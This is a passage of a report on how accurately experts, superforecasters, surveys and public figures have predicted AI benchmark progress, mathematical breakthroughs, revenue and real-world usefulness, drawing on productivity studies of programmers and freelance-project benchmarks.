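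The panel has also forecast political reactions to dangerous models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. On 12 June 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, though that distinction would have mattered very little to someone using the forecast to plan for interruptions to service.

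Some of the panel's broader questions will be harder to grade. One described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts to predict which one panelists would choose in 2030 as closest to reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first presented this as the chance that the scenario would happen, then changed the wording after critics pointed out that experts had been predicting other panelists' opinions.

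The panelists have revised their views only modestly. In both 2025 and 2026, they rated how important AI would likely be in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### AI researchers on famous mathematics problems

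AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The two longest predicted waits were 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 22 years for proving theorems that a top journal would publish.

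In another survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous open problem, according to Todd. OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later, in September 2026. The 2023 estimate comes to about 2050, so the researchers' estimate seems to have become four years later while AI was improving. But Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' whole distributions instead of taking a median, which could explain the difference.

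AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This task had probably met that standard before OpenAI published the proof, which makes the error slightly larger.

Question wording had a large effect on other dates in these surveys. Half of the researchers gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by given years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which wording was more accurate. An effect of that size would not make the mathematics forecast accurate, since halving its 27 years still gives 2037.

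The researchers were also inconsistent about how soon a surprise might happen. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 if science continued without major disruption. Those tasks include solving famous mathematics problems, so anyone who believed that forecast should have given at least a 10% chance of a solution by 2027. A median in the 2050s seems to imply much more confidence that a solution was far off.

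Enthusiasts may be more likely to answer a survey about AI's future, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists as a known weakness of expert surveys. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. If enthusiasts were still overrepresented, the field as a whole must have been even further from predicting the proofs.

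The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did better on a similar question. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. Their question was easier because substantial help was enough, and they may have known about the olympiad results of July 2025. The 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but it did not indicate that the event was about a year away. Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

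### Whether the errors shrank

| Who forecast, and when | What | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, from 2019 | 69 questions on AI progress | Various | No overall bias; benchmarks too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Average chance of four AI results | 9.7% | All four happened |
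| Experts, 2022 | Average chance of the same results | 24.6% | All four happened |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
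| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Expert panel, 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Solving a famous mathematics problem | About 2050 | September 2026 |
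| AI researchers, 2024 | Solving a famous mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

There is weak evidence that forecasters have improved since 2022. Their average error, measured in log-odds, was 1.2 on MATH and MMLU in June 2022 and 0.54 in 2025 on the four AI Digest survey benchmarks scored as percentages. Both groups were forecasting about a year ahead, but the forecasters and benchmarks were different. And if Google had published Minerva's result a day later, the 2022 average would have been about 0.57, almost the same as in 2025.

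Shorter horizons did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. Open Philanthropy found no relation between accuracy and the time left until a question resolved. The Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath became much more accurate during 2025 as new scores came in, but scores on LiveCodeBench Pro passed the expert panel's one-year forecast within weeks. Benchmark records can stay unchanged for months and then jump when a company releases a model, so a forecaster with a short horizon has to predict the release as well as the trend. The AI researchers' forecasts, which had the longest horizons, still had by far the largest errors when measured in years.

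Evidence on whether forecasters improve with practice is mixed. Steinhardt did well after a year of studying other people's mistakes, but Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU two years in a row. Todd's early forecasts for the expert panel were too low. Todd attributes this to placing estimates halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, and to measuring progress in percentage points, which understates gains at low scores. Todd reports better results after correcting both habits, and in October 2026 thought a forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon was on track. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

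Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks, but her January 2026 forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was too low. She expected the best model to gain 15 points by the end of the year, reaching 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a gain of 20 points. Forecasters who correct for last year's error risk making the opposite one if the pace of progress has changed.

Better starting figures would probably have helped most. Part of the AI Digest respondents' error on revenue, like part of Cotra's, came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The respondents' median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from $4.7 billion. The same growth from the correct $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the result. The rest of the error came from not foreseeing that revenue would grow almost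 fivefold.

Similarly, AI Digest told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the gain respondents expected, in log-odds, to 45% gives a forecast of 71% instead of 62%, which removes nearly half of the error. The expert panel's time-horizon forecast also started from an old figure. When the survey opened, Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to a few organisations, but METR had not yet published the model's time horizon of 3.1 hours. If the experts had applied the growth they expected to that figure, they would have forecast about 7 hours.

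These calculations assume that people forecast by multiplying the starting figure. Even if they do, correcting that figure would not always have helped. Panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of US working hours in late 2024, and most expected 4% by the end of 2025. Todd gives the result as 5.7%, so their forecast seems to have been too low. But a later version of the study behind the 2% estimate gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Doubling that midpoint would have given 8.2%, which is 2.5 percentage points above Todd's figure, while the original forecast was 1.7 points below it.

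## Why higher scores do not translate directly into useful work

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still badly misjudge how useful the model will be to its users. If we expect higher scores to lead to more useful work, we are assuming that a model that does better on single tasks will also finish whole jobs, and that people will accept the results. We are also assuming that using the model takes less time than doing the work by hand, and that people use the time they save to finish more products. Since 2025, better models have made agents much more likely to finish a job, but they have done less to help the people who have to check and release the work.

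### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of such jobs.

| Success on each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
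| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Errors compound over many steps, so a model with an excellent score on short tasks can be useless for long ones. But usefulness can also grow faster than scores. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a benchmark of short tasks, yet it takes an agent from failing most 100-step jobs to finishing about nine in ten.

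Real mistakes aren't independent, and an agent can repair some of them. If the 95% agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its error rate falls to 2.5% a step and it finishes 60% of the 20-step jobs. If it fixes four in five, it finishes 82%, even though its first attempt at each step is no more accurate.

Mistakes also cluster in particular jobs. Suppose an agent does ten jobs of 20 steps each, makes no mistakes on nine of them and gets half the steps wrong on the tenth. It still gets 95% of all steps right, but it finishes 90% of the jobs, instead of the 36% expected if every step had an independent 5% chance of going wrong.

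METR's time-horizon results suggest that agents finish long tasks more often than a constant error rate would imply. With a constant error rate, an agent that has an even chance of finishing a one-hour task would finish a four-hour task 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. The curve METR originally fitted to its results gives about 23%. Some of the difference probably comes from long tasks that happen to suit the agent, and some from agents fixing their own mistakes.

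An agent can only repair a mistake it can detect. If it misunderstands what the client wants, it can check every step, find no errors and still deliver the wrong thing. Programmers usually clear up such misunderstandings by talking.

### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole jobs. Its 240 projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers, came from fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, any files needed, and the work a professional produced. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

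Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time. An agent gets no credit for a nearly finished project.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, which means it succeeded at about six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so most of its successes were on cheap projects. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as one that ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Playing the video would have revealed the error, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and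 fix their work.

By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Anthropic lists 21.3% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company also says that Fable 5.2 tests its work as it goes. That would help with the failures of 2025, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from it.

If every project consisted of 20 independent steps, an agent would need to raise its success rate on each step from 83% to 96% to raise its score from 2.5% to 41.3%. A forecaster who saw only the improvement on single steps could easily have underestimated the increase in finished work.

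The index still leaves out a lot of what makes freelance work hard. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to do the job, whereas a real client may not know what they want until they see a first version.

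The client also has to check whether the agent succeeded. By the break-even rule from the bug-fixing example, an agent with a 41.3% success rate saves money on a $200 project if running it and checking the result cost less than about $83. At a 2.5% success rate, the limit was $5. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's version, which a client wouldn't have.

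Mazeika and colleagues call their measure of savings autoflation. It is the percentage fall in the cost of completing the whole set of projects when each is done by the cheapest successful method. It counts the agent's cost only on projects where the agent succeeds, so it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the time spent identifying them.

### Code that maintainers would accept

Automatic tests do some of the checking in programming, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, care about more than whether the tests pass. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

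Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates averaged 35 points below.

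Some rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the work, so better prompts or a round of feedback might have made many of the changes acceptable. Other conditions favored the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally require, and the human-written fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

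Models with similar scores could differ in how usable their code was. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was of much lower quality. Scores and acceptance also improved at different times. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its code. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed on quality. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in quality.

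Better models were therefore reducing this problem by late 2025. Acceptance may have been rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. The difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

### The time it takes to use a model

A programmer can spend longer getting acceptable code from a model than writing it by hand. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.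 When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before the coin flips, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. The researchers also gave a detailed description of the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

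The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so it was reasonable to predict some speed-up. The programmers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. After the study, they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers knew well, where they needed help least.

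The trial was small, and its 95% interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%. More than half of the programmers had never used Cursor before. The projects were also hard for AI because they averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time.

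Earlier experiments had found gains in other settings. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Among 4,867 programmers, those with access to an AI tool that suggested code completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10 points). A count of finished tasks can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having programmers define each task before the coin flip.

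METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

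*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's explanation, because leaving out such tasks would lower the average. But 12% is still modest, so the missing tasks would have to be very different from the measured ones to produce the large speed-ups that some programmers report.

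Better tools had probably ended the slowdown by early 2026, but the size of the speed-up is still very uncertain. Programmers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that it helps them, but the programmers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

### From more code to more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a software company that paid for AI tools without limits. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

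AI probably caused only part of that rise. The researchers compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to allow for other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. Two methods that compared users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

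The programmers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than the total. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing the code became the hard part. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, so the extra code was not obviously bad, though that measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

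The gains also varied with the age of the code. Output rose 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference is consistent with METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers worked on old and very large projects.

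The study also offers rare direct evidence on whether better models increase output. Anthropic released three models during the period, two of which programmers widely regarded as major advances. AI users did not gain measurably more than non-users after any of the releases. But by the last release only 36 programmers were working without AI, and people adopted the new models gradually, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. Output rose with each programmer's accumulated use of AI, which could mean people need practice, or just that productive people use the tools more.

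*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to compare AI users with similar people who did not use it. The number of code changes that programmers saved rose 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once they also had interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work by themselves. But programmers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school. Quartz (2026) reports a larger gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

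The loss continued after release. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not. They explain that human effort limits the gains, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

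As a simplified example, suppose that output depends equally on the amount of coding, *C*, and the amount of other human work, *H*, and that both start at 1. A standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (0.5 ÷ *C*³ + 0.5 ÷ *H*³)^(−1/3).

If coding rises by 180% and the other work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. If people also did 50% more of the other work, output would rise by 80%. A company in this position would gain far more from faster reviews and decisions than from a better coding model, unless the model could take over some of that work too.

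AI companies may be getting larger gains. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the estimate depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.

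Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor to OpenAI's Codex project produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. AI models estimated how long the work would have taken. The result shows that very large gains can happen on some days, but it provides little evidence about the average programmer or about whether customers benefited.

### Patel's claim about impressive and useful models

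Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models were becoming impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict" (Patel, 2025). A timeline here is a forecast of when AI will match people at nearly all work. Patel added that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have believed it could automate half of all knowledge work.

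Patel argued that this is because models cannot learn on the job. He described a biologist who must decide whether dots on a slide are macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's other tasks change from day to day. A person can learn each new task from a few corrections, while building a separate training program for each would cost more than it is worth.

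Many people instead blame slow adoption, arguing that companies take years to reorganise around any new technology. Patel rejected this on the grounds that companies hire people all the time, and a model that could really do a person's job would be easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. The company that He and colleagues studied is some evidence against Patel, since output there took ten months to double even though everyone had unlimited access to the tools. But newer models arrived during those months, so slow adoption may not explain the whole delay.

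Patel also pointed to revenue. He argued that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for models that could replace knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. This overstated the gap, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, three orders of magnitude below $30 trillion.

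Revenue is now the best evidence against the claim about usefulness. Patel expected models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026. Even the AI Digest survey's respondents, many of whom had short timelines, predicted far too little revenue.

Revenue measures what customers spend, which can rise much faster than what they get for it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per programmer, while pull requests per programmer rose 1.7-fold. The spending could still have been worthwhile, because $856 is a small part of a programmer's monthly salary. Rapid revenue growth is good evidence that models are useful, because customers who got nothing would eventually stop paying, but it is a poor measure of how useful they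 are.

Better models have most reduced the problems in the agent's own work, such as unfinished projects, corrupted files and badly written code. Progress has been much less clear where people must supply unwritten knowledge, review the results or decide what is worth building. Patel's explanation covers the unwritten knowledge well, but it works less well for the shortage of reviewers, which got worse because the agents were producing so much. The two studies of programmers' output appeared before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their findings may be out of date.

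Patel has since changed his mind about the pace of progress, though not about this weakness. In 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build human-level AI. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. He bases this partly on an assessment METR made during three months inside Anthropic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive.

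## Public predictions that practical use was near

Patel's forecast is one of many public predictions that language models would soon do valuable work. People usually make these predictions in interviews, blog posts and tweets, without a rule for deciding whether they came true. Some of the best-known forecasters run the companies that sell the models. In several cases, models became as capable or as widely used as predicted long before they became as reliable.

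### What people expected of GPT-3

In *GPT-3: What's it good for?* (2020), an industry column from Cambridge University Press, Robert Dale sorted possible uses by how much the truth of the output mattered and whether a person could check it. He considered fiction, poetry and game dialogue fine, and writing aids fairly safe because the user could accept, reject or edit each draft. He warned against systems that answer questions or give advice, since a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether the system's answer is right.

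Dale relied mostly on products that had already appeared. OtherSideAI had just raised $2.6 million for a tool that turned a few points into a full email, Copy.ai wrote advertisements, and Kriya.ai sold 200 personalised requests for introductions for $9. According to a leaked price list, OpenAI planned to charge $100 a month for two million tokens, or $50 per million. At 300 tokens per request, 200 requests would cost Kriya.ai $3. If customers rejected two drafts for each one they kept, the cost would rise to $9, the same amount Kriya.ai charged.

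Enthusiasts expected much more, though they seldom gave a date. The Guardian claimed in a headline that a robot had written an entire essay, but its editors had picked the best parts of eight outputs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, tried to lower expectations, tweeting that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model sometimes made very silly mistakes.

Dario Amodei, who helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, recalled bolder forecasts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said that around 2019, he and others expected that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code, talk like people and know as much as they do. They based this on models costing $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which kept improving with more data and computing power. Most of the forecast had come true by early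 2025. That is an impressive record if Amodei remembers it correctly, but he listed the predictions after the fact, when it is easy to forget the ones that failed.

By early 2023 people were paying for programming assistants and chatbots, two kinds of product that Dale's column had not singled out. GitHub Copilot had been on general sale since June 2022, and OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023. Copilot fits Dale's rule well because a programmer checks each suggestion, but ChatGPT doesn't, because people used it for the kind of questions Dale considered too risky. Dale was right about what people should trust GPT-3 to do, but this was a poor predictor of how they would use its successors.

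### Gwern's look ahead from 2022

Two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern Branwen made predictions for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). Gwern assumed that models would keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. Gwern later added notes on how the predictions turned out.

Gwern's worst error was to expect that the largest companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public work directly with their models. Gwern thought they would use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while start-ups built the striking applications. ChatGPT came out about six months later, and the large companies rushed to release their own chatbots. In the notes, Gwern calls this the most important wrong prediction but does not feel bad about it, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. That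 is a fair defence of not predicting ChatGPT's success, but Gwern could still have allowed for the possibility of a surprise and did not.

Gwern also expected agents to go almost overnight from a frustrating research topic to something a customer could adapt to a new task. They would chat, write code, and fill in forms and spreadsheets. Gwern thought they would come from a successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that handled many kinds of task, and that outsiders would get no access to it. A company with good enough agents, Gwern reasoned, would rather "sell employees" than tokens. Gwern foresaw the ability fairly well but was wrong about where agents would come from and who the customers would be. Google instead put DeepMind to work on a rival to ChatGPT, and agents grew out of language models. OpenAI's Operator appeared in January 2025, about eight months after Gwern's two years were up, and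 customers could subscribe to it.

One of the best guesses was Gwern's suggestion, listed among the "wildcards", that computer proofs in mathematics might be close to a sudden jump. His reasons were that models were getting better at code, at writing out intermediate steps and at absorbing mathematics from text. Three years later, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gwern said "perhaps" and gave no probability, so nobody can score the guess, but it would have prepared a reader better than the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast.

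Gwern marked other predictions as only partly right. One was that models would keep learning from experience once developers trained them continuously. According to the notes, research still supports this but nobody uses it in practice. Patel blames this lack of continual learning for models' limited usefulness. Some predictions have no verdict. Gwern thought Google's PaLM would remain about the largest model of its type, which is hard to check because companies have since stopped publishing the sizes of many models.

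### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022 to 2026

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next five years that he meant to be realistic. The share of his predictions that an outside grader marked totally correct fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Kokotajlo did better on technical questions than on social ones. He predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a reader of the evaluation pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵. He also predicted that by 2023 revenue would repay training costs within about a year, which the grader counted among the most impressive predictions. But he thought excitement would fade in 2024, when chatbots would already have most of the users they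 were going to get. Their use kept growing instead.

In the scenario, Kokotajlo predicted that "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model work together on a task, would do some impressive things in 2024, but that for most tasks nobody could get them to do "OK all the time". That fits what independent testers found when they tried the coding agent Devin around the end of that year. He also expected models that write notes to themselves to get distracted and drift into gibberish, which was too pessimistic. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, performed much better because it wrote out its intermediate steps. The grader also thought that Kokotajlo had underestimated what models could do.

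Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who didn't notice the date on Kokotajlo's scenario could mistake it for a garbled but reasonable history. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped Kokotajlo with a later scenario. The grader changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, another of Kokotajlo's colleagues. Neither judgement is therefore fully independent, but the wording and the scores are public, so anyone can regrade them.

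### Altman on agents and new discoveries

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He had inside knowledge, since OpenAI released its Operator agent later that month. Because "might" makes the prediction impossible to prove wrong, it should be judged by what a reader would have taken it to mean.

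By the end of 2025, agents could do some paid work, but not reliably. In October the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. People used agents heavily for programming and very little elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $500 million by September, with use up more than tenfold in three months. It also concludes that agents designed to operate a user's computer, such as ChatGPT agent, had trouble attracting users.

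AI helped raise output at the software company that He and colleagues studied, so Altman was right about programmers at some companies. But someone who had planned to replace a bookkeeper or travel agent with an AI agent in 2025 would have been disappointed.

Altman did better in June 2025, when he predicted that AI would produce novel insights in 2026. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* scored his forecasts in February 2026. It found only early signs of such insights and rated his record as mixed but right in direction. That May, OpenAI's AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath Erdős suggested that reliability was still low, but Altman had not promised high reliability.

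### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The first prediction was therefore due by 10 September 2025. He offered the second, for March 2026, only as a possibility, though many people repeated it as a firm prediction.

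Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected them to become more productive as long as AI was bad at these tasks. His prediction about how much code AI would write therefore did not imply that nine in ten programmers would lose their jobs.

He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all programmers everywhere, he was badly wrong. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the kinder reading, that he meant his own company, and examined it about seven months after the statement. The answer depended on what counted as code:

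- A minority of Anthropic's teams had AI write about 90% of the lines they merged.
- Across the whole company, AI wrote around 50% of merged lines.
- If the count included every useful script, even those that somebody ran once and threw away, the share was probably closer to 90%.

Most people would take the claim to mean the share of merged lines across the company, so the prediction had failed. Palazzolo and Drew, in *Why Anthropic’s Coding Prediction Hasn’t Panned Out*, had called it a miss in September, as the six months ran out. Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several other companies. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

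Redwood Research estimated the size of the error by treating "three to six months" as a forecast with a median of four and a half months. That implies about a 65% chance that it would happen within six months and a 35% chance that it would not. A forecaster who had given 75% to the actual outcome would have beaten Amodei by log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.1 bits, where one bit means giving twice the probability to what happened. Redwood thought its own forecast would have won by a little over one bit, which made Amodei's a clear mistake but not an absurd one. Redwood expected Anthropic to reach 90% after nine to 15 months.

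Later figures make even that look slightly early. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* summarises a report from Anthropic that AI wrote over 80% of its merged production code in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's statement. If the share had passed 90%, Anthropic would probably have reported that instead, although Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had put it at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026.

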